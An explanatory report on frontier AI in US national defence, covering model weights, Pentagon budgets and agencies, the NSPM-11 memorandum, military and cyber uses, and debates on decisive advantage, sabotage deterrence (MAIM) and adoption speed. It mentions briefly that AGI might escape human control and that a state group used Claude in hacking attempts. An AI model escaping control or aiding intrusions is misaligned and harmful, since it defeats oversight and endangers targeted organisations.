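# Frontier AI and national defence: what it means for technology firms and their workers

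## What is frontier AI, and who controls it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that developers build on them. A model that counted as frontier two years ago may now be cheap and ordinary. Much of the AI that armed forces already use does a single job, such as finding vehicles in satellite photographs. A frontier model can translate a letter, write computer code or work through a long task with other software, without its developer having to rebuild it for each one. A handful of firms, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the United States, make the leading models and sell them mostly to commercial customers.

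Governments want to use the same models for military and intelligence work. This raises the question of who controls them, which arose less with earlier military technology because the state had usually commissioned it and often owned it.

### Weights, and why one model has many uses

The core of a frontier model is a very large set of numbers called weights. A language model takes in text split into small pieces and uses its weights to calculate how likely each possible next piece is. The weights start out random. During training, computers compare the model's predictions with real text, calculate whether raising or lowering each weight would improve the predictions, adjust all the weights slightly, and repeat the process over trillions of pieces. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks with checkable results, so that it follows instructions rather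 than only continuing a text.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of money, but the resulting weights can be copied as easily as any other large file. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights. Others keep them on servers they control and sell access, so customers can send requests and receive answers without holding the file. These developers can refuse a customer, alter the model or withdraw it. The US Commerce Department put certain unpublished weights under export control in January 2025, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

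A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses. Frontier models are dual-use in an unusually strong sense, because civilian and military users can work with exactly the same weights. An office worker might ask a model to sort two hundred customer complaints in Spanish and summarise the common ones, while an intelligence analyst asks it to do the same with two hundred intercepted messages in Persian. The documents, the secrecy of the network and the purpose differ, but the skill is the same. A maker of machine tools can often sell civilians a less precise version, but it is much harder to sell a model that reads contracts well and captured papers badly. The developer can forbid some uses by contract or train the model to refuse certain requests, but neither removes the underlying ability.

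Much of what the US Department of Defense wants from AI is close to office and factory work. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $500 million for projects that cover intelligence reporting and cyber operations, but also manufacturing and maintenance. The main practical difference is where the model runs. An analyst cannot send secret documents to a company's ordinary servers, so the model has to run on the government's protected networks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on its AI policy records that in May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their models there.

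### From state programmes to private firms

For much of the twentieth century, the US government paid for the technologies that mattered most to its armed forces and decided who else could have them. The Manhattan Project made the first atomic bombs in government-owned plants run by contractors. The Pentagon's research agency funded ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. The armed forces developed the Global Positioning System and deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000.

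Private companies now account for most releases of frontier AI models and most investment in the infrastructure behind them, and they own most of the world's large AI computing clusters, according to Stanford HAI. Expertise has also shifted to industry, which supplied 13% of the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in the Congress of 2017–18 and 37% in the Congress that began in 2025. The share of witnesses from government fell from 35% to 10%.

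Private investment in AI in the United States was $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy. This was a record, and the first time the department had given them their own budget line, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). Private investors therefore put in about $21 for every dollar the Pentagon requested. Even this comparison overstates the government's position in frontier AI, because $9.4 billion of the request was for aerial drones and most of the rest was for craft that operate on or under the sea.

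The comparison is rough, because investors backed AI companies of every kind and a budget request is not the same as spending. Actual Pentagon commitments are harder to see. Stanford HAI identified $810 million in federal AI contracts and other transaction agreements (a flexible contract form, exempt from most procurement rules) for 2024. The Pentagon's share was 74.1%, or about $600 million. The count comes from a public procurement database that omits classified contracts, so the true total is probably higher, but it would have to be several hundred times larger to match the private sum.

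The Pentagon has since asked for much more. Its fiscal 2027 request includes $46 billion for what it calls sovereign AI infrastructure and another $2.9 billion for two smaller AI programmes. The Department of War wants large shared computing centres, many of them government-owned, to replace the scattered clusters of chips that its offices have bought piecemeal. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, describes the $46 billion as a multi-year effort. The whole AI request equals about a sixth of a single year of private investment, and it is mainly for computing capacity. The published description mentions a "strategic training core", which suggests that the department means to train some models itself, but it does not propose a government-built rival to the leading commercial models.

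The money was not secure either. The request was part of a $350 billion package that the administration hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget bills by simple majority. By July 2026, leading Republican appropriators had expressed doubts about that plan, according to *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026). Lackey's firm, Onebrief, sells AI planning software to the military, an interest Lackey acknowledges, and the article argues that Congress should set aside money for such software. Its account of the appropriators' doubts does not depend on that argument.

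Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that cloud companies built the computing and AI firms built the models. In Nguyen's view, this makes the United States a very large customer for something it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Nguyen's assessment appears with a separate one by Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, which the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published in June 2026.

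The first part of that description needs some qualification, because public money did support AI research. Federal agencies awarded $15.9 billion in AI-related grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI, mostly through the National Science Foundation and the health department, but this did not give the government a frontier model. "Cannot replicate" is best read as a judgement about present budgets and staff, since a state could in principle train a large model. The phrase still fits the spending figures well as a description of the position in 2026. The government can make laws and is a major customer, but it does not possess the core technology, so it has to get what it wants from firms by contract, persuasion or legal compulsion.

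### The American agencies

Several US bodies deal with these firms, and a few have recently changed their names. The largest is the Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, which runs the armed forces. President Donald Trump rebranded it the Department of War by executive order in 2025, although a formal change also needs an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

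The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) supplies AI tools across the department. Its best-known programme is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders direct operations. On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). It did so because Trump had ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term does not mark a technical advance. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that exceed human abilities. Existing AI regulations stay as they are unless Congress changes them.

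The office's programmes and partnerships continued under the new name, but it is now harder for outsiders to tell who runs them. Vincent found that the office's website lists only two officials, fewer than before the redesign, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was in charge of Maven. This is a practical problem for a supplier, or for a member of Congress with a complaint about the software.

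The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) is the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. It opened in Silicon Valley in 2015 to reach companies that did not normally sell to the military. Its budget is small by Pentagon standards. MeriTalk puts the fiscal 2027 request at $956 million.

US law groups the intelligence agencies as the Intelligence Community, which a Director of National Intelligence coordinates. It includes the Central Intelligence Agency and several Pentagon organisations. One of these, the National Security Agency (NSA), intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive computer systems. The NSA therefore has an interest both in using frontier AI models and in guarding against their theft or misuse. Its AI Security Center works on the latter.

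The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small civilian body in the Commerce Department, outside the defence and intelligence world, that tests frontier models. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its independence is now in some doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relying on a report by the news site The Information, said that in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November the Associated Press reported that staff were answering informally to a White House office, and that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried the story.

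### The June 2026 memorandum

The main statement of US policy on AI for these agencies is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June 2026. It applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role, and it has four "pillars". Adoption means getting the most advanced frontier models to national security staff without delay. Adaptation means fitting commercial or open-source AI to government purposes, and using customised or in-house systems where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. Assurance requires agencies to ensure that their AI works reliably and stays under control, and that no supplier can disable a system the armed forces depend on. Accountability leaves commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use, and bars the agencies from using AI for censorship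 or unlawful surveillance. The memorandum replaces National Security Memorandum-25 (NSM-25), which President Joe Biden issued in October 2024.

Some terms in the assurance pillar have exact meanings. "Robustness" is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. "Steerability" is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and "controllability" is the ability to monitor and correct what it does. These are standards for agencies to apply. The memorandum is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, so it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and a later president can replace it as easily as Trump replaced NSM-25. It also depends on Congress for funding. Most of its specific tasks had deadlines of 90 or 120 days, which fell on 3 September and 3 October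 2026.

How much the replacement changed is disputed. NSM-25's full title, given in the policy database AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* entry, included both the use of AI for national security and AI's "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness". Under Biden's approach, as Nguyen describes it, firms could volunteer their frontier models for testing through a civilian standards body, and the government pressed for shared international norms. NSPM-11 brings testing into the national security agencies and makes assurance a term of the contract. The White House said the old memorandum had slowed adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers.

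Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology, sees more continuity than change. In his reading, the insistence that human commanders remain responsible for AI matches both the Biden memorandum and what experts from both parties have argued for years. Horowitz served under Biden, so he has some reason to stress what survived. But the two views are largely compatible, because a government can keep the same principle about human responsibility while it moves the testing elsewhere and becomes stricter with suppliers. Horowitz expected the provisions on suppliers to draw the most attention, and thought they stemmed from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the limits the firm had placed on military use of its model.

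## Is frontier AI a national security asset?

A national security asset is something whose possession, loss or denial would materially change a state's security. Nuclear weapons and a reliable supply of oil both qualify. People who put frontier AI in the same class give four reasons. They argue that the models already make armed forces and intelligence agencies more effective, that a state with a large enough lead in AI could overpower its rivals, that rivals would sabotage an AI project to prevent this, and that a model needs guarding because an enemy could copy it. One can accept some of these reasons and reject others. The evidence for current military and intelligence use comes from past events, whereas the claims about overpowering rivals depend on forecasts about more capable systems.

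### What the models already do

Frontier models can speed up much of the desk work that military and intelligence staff do. If staff then produce better plans or notice threats sooner, the state is more secure. The public evidence for this is uneven.

Everyday use is well established. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models such as Google's Gemini. By May 2026 more than 1.3 million people had used it and entered tens of millions of prompts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026). Even at 99 million prompts, the average user would have made fewer than 80 requests in about five months, or roughly four a week. Access is broad, but these figures don't measure whether any unit plans or fights better.

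An unnamed Pentagon official told the newspaper that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used to take nine to twelve months to write its operations orders for Central and South America and the Caribbean, but took about six weeks with generative AI. That is a cut of at least 84%, though the official gave no comparison of the orders' quality.

The Washington Examiner, citing a Washington Post report, says the US military paired Anthropic's Claude with the Maven Smart System in the war in Iran to sift classified data from satellites and other surveillance in real time. The systems reportedly suggested hundreds of targets, gave their precise locations and sped up the campaign. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", which is compatible with software that proposes targets for people to approve.

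US intelligence agencies stated in their annual threat assessment of March 2026 that AI had influenced targeting and streamlined decisions in recent conflicts, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. The military was using Maven before it added a frontier model, and the reports on Iran do not separate Claude's contribution from Maven's.

A sceptic can also accept all of this and still deny that it amounts to an advantage. If both sides in a war can get models of similar quality, neither gains an edge. Either would still suffer without them, as an army would without radios, so the models would count as an asset in the sense that a state needs them. That is a weaker claim than officials usually make when they talk of dominance.

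The case is firmer in cyber operations. An unknown flaw in widely used software can let an attacker in, but a defender who finds it first can repair it. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found and exploited such flaws in long-established, essential software. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber found similar flaws and could use them in attacks, according to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The developers at first let only trusted companies and government bodies use these models, so that defenders could start repairs. CSIS also relays a report that Mythos could breach the government's most sensitive classified systems within hours, but it gives no details of the testing, so this claim deserves less weight.

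Tests also show that AI models are getting better at cyber tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in December 2025 that leading models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. It estimated that the length of task a model could finish unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. Those figures predate Mythos, and test tasks usually don't include a defender watching for attacks.

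In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, but only a few of the intrusions succeeded. By December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had reported that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

Whether frontier models make a state safer depends on whether attackers or defenders act faster. CSIS argues that defenders can gain the advantage if they use the models to find and repair flaws quickly, but it acknowledges that the best results for AI-assisted defence come from pilots and controlled settings. If attackers adopt the tools at once and water utilities take years, a country would be less safe than before. But a government without such models would be even less safe, because it could not find the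 flaws in its own systems first or judge what an enemy might have found.

### A decisive advantage

A much larger claim concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks, and the superintelligence that might follow it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later started an AI investment fund, gave the best-known version of the argument in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that AI able to do AI research would improve itself rapidly. A state with such AI could soon run billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would make a century of progress in weapons in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years would then be enough to defeat any rival.

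Aschenbrenner extends this argument even to rivals with nuclear weapons. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones might disable them, and mass-produced interceptors might stop any missiles the enemy still launched. If AI improved itself quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough.

The evidence is an analogy with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers, but it had a technological lead that Aschenbrenner puts at 20 to 30 years. It won the ground war in 100 hours with 292 dead, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000.

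These figures show what a lead in fielded equipment can do. Factories had already built the guided bombs and night sights that won the war, and coalition soldiers had trained with them for years. The analogy doesn't explain how a lead in AI research would become a lead in equipment, which is the step that most needs proof. Aschenbrenner's partial answer is that superhuman hacking might cripple an enemy's forces without any new factories. The analogy is also limited because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

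Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation that does much work for the US government, took a more cautious position before a Senate subcommittee. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), drew on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. Mitre asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. Such a model might yield a "wonder weapon", for example a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not retaliate in kind.

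Mitre presents a decisive advantage from AGI as one possibility among several. AGI might instead shift the balance of power gradually, teach amateurs to make dangerous weapons or escape human control. The race to build it might also start a war, because governments would act on their beliefs about a rival's capabilities, whether or not they were right. On the gradual shift, Mitre observes that armed forces have historically gained more from being able to adopt a technology than from inventing it first. The testimony is therefore a reason to prepare for a decisive advantage, though it is only weak evidence that AGI will provide one.

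The main objection is that no state may get far enough ahead. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, point out that American and Chinese capabilities have advanced in manageable steps, with China about six months behind. They add that a follower could steal the leader's model, and that nuclear powers could probably harden their forces enough to still be able to retaliate.

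Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, also doubts that progress will come in every field at once. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects AI to help much less in fields such as biology and strategic decision-making, where causes interact in complicated ways. Scientists still have to validate discoveries, and factories still have to make products.

Those who fear a decisive lead reply that a small gap in time could still mean a large gap in ability. If AI takes over AI research, six months could separate a roughly human-level system from one far beyond it. The disagreement therefore depends on how much automated research would speed up progress, which can't be determined from military history. Events in 2026 gave some support to both sides. Mythos was so much better than earlier models at finding software flaws that its developer would not release it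 to the public, which makes Mitre's cyber example more credible. But the improvement was concentrated in one field, as Mazarr would predict.

Aschenbrenner's wider record is mixed. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his 2024 forecasts, Dubach finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead would make AI development safer, because a country two years ahead, unlike one only two months ahead, could stop for six months to check that it could control its systems. But rivals can see the lead being built. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller of RAND recommend that the United States concentrate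 on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes. They propose making the country's AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against AI-enabled forces, without trying to win or slow a race.

### Congress and AGI

Some members of Congress want the Pentagon to prepare for AGI. In June 2026 Pat Harrigan, a Republican representative from North Carolina, proposed an addition to the annual defence bill. Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's chief AI officer or any successor, wording that would cover the renamed Super Intelligence Office. The initiative would define levels of AGI, run war games about it and plan for an acute crisis, including how the Pentagon would work with AI developers and operators of large computing clusters. A separate team would monitor China's progress and write a classified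 assessment at least once a year.

Two of the duties would affect AI firms directly. The Pentagon would draw up ways to protect model weights and other technical secrets from foreign states, and might borrow from the Energy Department's rules for nuclear secrets. It would also study whether to run its own centralised, highly secure project to develop AGI, but would not be required to start one.

Harrigan would also require at least half of the technical staff to have a graduate education in AI or a related subject, or equivalent experience. An exchange programme would place staff in AI laboratories and companies for at least 90 days at a time. The proposal does not depend on Aschenbrenner being right, because a government can sensibly plan for an event it thinks unlikely. The amendment's definition of AGI also covers weapons science, cyber offence, persuasion and self-improvement, so it includes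 dangers well short of world domination.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If a lead in AI could be decisive, other states have a reason to stop anyone from getting one. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, developed this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age. It works in five steps:

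1. A state believes that a rival with sole control of superintelligence could dominate it. It also fears that the rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone.
2. It therefore watches the rival's AI projects, by spying or through agreed inspections. The main warning sign is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers.
3. If it sees this coming, it threatens to disable the project. It might begin quietly, for example by corrupting a training run.
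4. If the rival carries on, it moves to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres and finally to wider hostilities.
5. Both sides expect this, so neither makes an all-out attempt to build superintelligence first.

On this account, frontier AI is a strategic asset because other states would treat it as a target. Most of what they targeted would be private property.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja argue that the vulnerability is real. They point to data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, lax security at most AI laboratories, and a chip supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years. They also recommend measures to make the threats less dangerous, including talks about what each side would not tolerate, inspections, and agreed steps of escalation.

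The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits because MAD rests on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM rests on a strike before the rival has finished building its AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the nuclear case. Let V be what a state would gain by winning, π the chance that a first strike disarms its enemy, D the damage the state suffers if the strike fails, and I the cost of attempting it. The strike breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so victory must be worth at least V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π to justify it.

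If, for illustration, D = 100 and I = 1, a strike with a one-in-ten chance of success makes sense only if victory is worth at least 910. If the chance is one in a hundred, victory must be worth at least 10,000. Weapons that survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines, keep π near zero, which makes waiting the better choice. In the paper's model of an AGI race, the loser has no such means of retaliation. It is also ruined if the winner builds something uncontrollable, so waiting does not keep it safe. MAIM is an attempt to supply the missing penalty early, while the leader's project can still fail.

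Critics doubt that the penalty would work. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, compares the proposal with seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the act that would trigger a response. A state must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, its rival must be able to see it cross, and both must understand where the line is. The other four require the threatened state to believe that its rival is able to act, to believe that its rival is willing to act, to expect to lose more than it could gain, and to weigh costs and benefits at all.

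The red line is a serious weakness because there may be no obvious day on which a recursion begins. AI already speeds up AI research, and its share of the work can grow a little with every model. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the things easiest for outsiders to count, such as chips and data centres, can mislead them. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American counterparts, partly because of better algorithms. A spy agency relying on such counts might miss a real breakthrough or mistake a new commercial cloud service for a weapons programme.

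Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact red line. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring nuclear retaliation, and nobody has tested the threat. They also say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. David Abecassis, whose criticism they address, thinks it could take days or weeks. The stability of the scheme depends on how long a recursion would take, which is unknown because none has been completed.

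Even a well-timed attack might only delay a project, because engineers can restart a corrupted training run from an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected about 11% of the machines it could have reached, according to MIRI. In MIRI's experience with tabletop exercises about an AI race, sabotage between the American and Chinese teams slowed both sides without stopping either.

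Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Smaller attacks are also dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might decide that sabotage was the greater risk.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that delay is still useful because it forces a rival to spend money on protection, and the rival's reaction reveals its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but it gives less support to the claim that MAIM would be stable. A government that expects to lose a few months' work and believes its survival depends on the result has a strong reason to continue.

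The authors argue more convincingly that many of these dangers come from the race itself. Rivals with poor information and a fear of domination might attack each other even if no one had named the practice. The critics' best response is to offer another way to reduce the fear. Mazarr proposes that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence, avoid falling far behind and make their infrastructure resilient. This avoids a permanent threat of war, but it works only if AI progress is gradual enough for these measures to keep up.

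Better AI could also undermine MAIM. Models that can find hidden software flaws make covert sabotage easier at first, but then help companies fix those flaws. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Inspections are also difficult because a data centre, unlike a missile in a silo, can serve office software in the morning and train a military model in the afternoon. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that treaties which count and cap weapons are the wrong model for it.

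### Denial: keeping the model from others

A model can also matter because of what would happen if someone else had it. Model weights are easy to copy, so a state keeps its advantage only if it can prevent copying. This applies even without superintelligence, since a model that finds flaws in banking software is already worth protecting from thieves.

Rivals probably want American models. In spring 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, accused groups based mainly in China of running industrial-scale campaigns to distil US frontier systems, according to the Washington Examiner. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers so that it gains some of that model's abilities. Outright theft would be more serious, because the thief would get the complete model. Wildeford and Delaney judged in 2025 that China could very likely steal one if it wanted to.

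Members of Congress have responded with the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill against distillation by foreign rivals. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review advanced chip sales to adversaries. Both bills had bipartisan support, according to The Cipher Brief.

Denial has limits because China can build strong models of its own. The Cipher Brief cites estimates that the best openly available Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to six months, while the research group Epoch AI puts the gap closer to seven. China also has unreleased models, so the true gap may be smaller or larger. In cyber operations, CSIS finds that most assessments put China slightly less than a year from matching the American models of spring 2026, if it has not matched them already. Even perfect security would therefore keep a given ability from China for only some months.

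Months can still be valuable, because a bank or power company needs roughly that long to repair the flaws that a new model has found. Denying access also works better against people who could never train a frontier model themselves. A terrorist group that cannot steal a dangerous model may have to wait years for an equivalent one to become freely available. The United States and China share an interest in keeping the most powerful models away from non-state actors, and in May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they would draw up a protocol to do so.

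A government that wants both denial and MAIM faces a trade-off, because the security that keeps spies away from the weights also makes a project harder to watch and sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this, advising states not to harden their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. A company that secures its weights as tightly as it can would support denial but undermine MAIM.

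### Does it matter who gets there first?

In the arguments from decisive advantage, deterrence and denial, it matters greatly who has the best model. Another school of thought holds that power goes to whoever uses the technology most widely and effectively.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, uses history to argue that a general-purpose technology strengthens a country through thousands of ordinary uses over several decades. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, yet the United States overtook other powers in productivity. Ding credits the wide base of mechanical engineers that America trained, who introduced machine tools and interchangeable parts to one industry after another.

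RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that American security officials are preparing for a short race to AGI when they face a long one to spread AI through the economy. By that standard, the United States is doing less well than the strength of its laboratories suggests. The Cipher Brief, citing Stanford's AI Index, ranks it 24th in the world for AI adoption at 28%, behind Singapore at 61% and the United Arab Emirates at 54%. But high adoption alone does not make a country powerful, since neither Singapore nor the Emirates is about to overtake the United States.

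Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a related conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades, because factories had to reorganise before they gained much from it. They distinguish inventing a method from building products, and both from the slower process of changing how people and institutions work. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. Their argument could plausibly extend to armed forces, because these are large institutions in which mistakes can be fatal, but secret programmes and the pressure of war might change the pace of adoption.

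Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who commented on NSPM-11, studied armed forces directly in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He found that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it requires and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Britain's navy pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies were using it far more effectively by the Second World War. Mitre cited this work to the Senate. Horowitz does not treat AGI as a distraction either; he worked with Mitre as a series editor of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

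A little arithmetic shows how slow adoption can cancel a lead. Suppose that state A has a certain model L months before state B has one as good. A then needs dA months to get the model into working use with its forces, and B needs dB months. Counting from the day A's model is ready, A fields it at month dA and B at month L + dB. A's advantage in the field is the difference:

advantage = L + dB − dA

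Suppose L = 6, dA = 18 and dB = 9. A fields its model at month 18 and B at month 15. A's advantage is 6 + 9 − 18 = −3 months, so B is first despite starting six months behind. A keeps an advantage only if it takes less than L months longer than B to field its model, which here means less than 15 months in total.

Under the same formula, if B steals the weights on the day A finishes the model, L falls from 6 to 0 and A's position worsens from −3 to −9 months. Guarding the weights is therefore worth six months to A, but it cannot by itself put A ahead. In this example, A would gain more by cutting its own delay from 18 months to nine.

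Real figures for the two delays are hard to find. If American models are three to seven months ahead of China's, the United States loses that advantage if it takes more than that much longer than China to field them. The Cipher Brief says that armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage, so a lead of that size looks fragile. It also stresses that China can direct its technology companies towards military work more easily than the United States can. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official now at a cybersecurity company, told the site that once models are good enough, the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster and has better operational data.

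Those who stress invention have several replies, and events in 2026 strengthened some of them. The Pentagon has shortened at least part of the delay. It brought more than a million people onto GenAI.mil in five months, and the May 2026 agreements added suppliers for its classified networks. Narayanan and Kapoor would reasonably say that trying a tool is different from reorganising work around it, and four requests a week per user is closer to trying it. The reported use of Claude in Iran is better evidence of fast adoption, because officers do not normally put experimental software into a wartime targeting process unless they expect it to be useful. Even then, the military added the model to an existing programme, Maven, which began in 2017.

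Another reply is that sufficiently capable AI would shorten the delays by writing the software that connects it to old systems or by designing weapons that robots could build. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on this. The evidence from 2026 supports it more for software than for physical equipment, and drones still have to be manufactured and delivered to soldiers who know how to use them. Ding's historical cases are also a less certain guide if AI can help speed its own adoption, which machine tools could not do.

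The formula also counts every month equally. If AI research were automated, the leader's model at month 18 might be far better than the one it started with, and the follower would be fielding an obsolete one. The case for a decisive advantage would then hold, but only if the leader could also field its newer model quickly, because a force that takes 18 months to field each model will always be fighting with one that is 18 months old.

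Cyber operations are the clearest exception to the argument about slow adoption. An intelligence agency can search foreign software for flaws with a model, computers and a few skilled people, without retraining an army. If country A develops such a model six months before country B, but takes two months to put it to work while B takes one, A still has a five-month lead in use. Defence is slower, because thousands of companies and utilities have to install the fixes. An attacker can therefore benefit from a new model almost at once, while the country that invented it may still be vulnerable a year later.

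## How far apart are commercial AI and defence needs?

Habit and organisation explain only part of the delay before armed forces put a new AI model to work. The rest comes from a gap between what AI firms sell and what defence agencies need, and the gap has four parts:

- **Access:** officials often cannot use the models and tools that anyone else can buy.
- **Fitness:** developers train the models for homes and offices, while war makes other demands.
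- **Secrets:** a model that learns from classified documents may repeat them to the wrong people.
- **Incentives:** the Pentagon is a small customer for the firms that would have to solve these problems.

### Access

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official who spoke to the news site DefenseScoop. The official pays for Anthropic's Claude and claimed to get as much done with it in 20 minutes at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed three shortcomings of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models. It had no application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model. Users could not build agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a series of steps unaided. The platform also did not work inside an email inbox.

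This estimate comes from one anonymous official who did not describe the tasks, and nobody timed the work. Another official at the same conference was much keener on the government's tools, and refused to look at any work that staff had not put through AI at least once. Two of the complaints conflict with other accounts. Users had built more than 100,000 agents on the platform by April 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026), and the Pentagon later added an API.

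A test by Silas Schaeffer, a contractor for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggests how both sides could be right. In DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*, Schaeffer describes an agent that wrote a news briefing every morning but could not email it, even to Schaeffer. Agents also could not read internal files or email. The API existed, but connections often failed. The platform kept no memory between conversations and could not produce a downloadable spreadsheet, so a user who wanted survey results in Excel had to copy the text and build the file by hand. Someone used to commercial agents might well say that GenAI.mil had none. Schaeffer's account makes a large difference in speed believable but does not support the figure of twelve.

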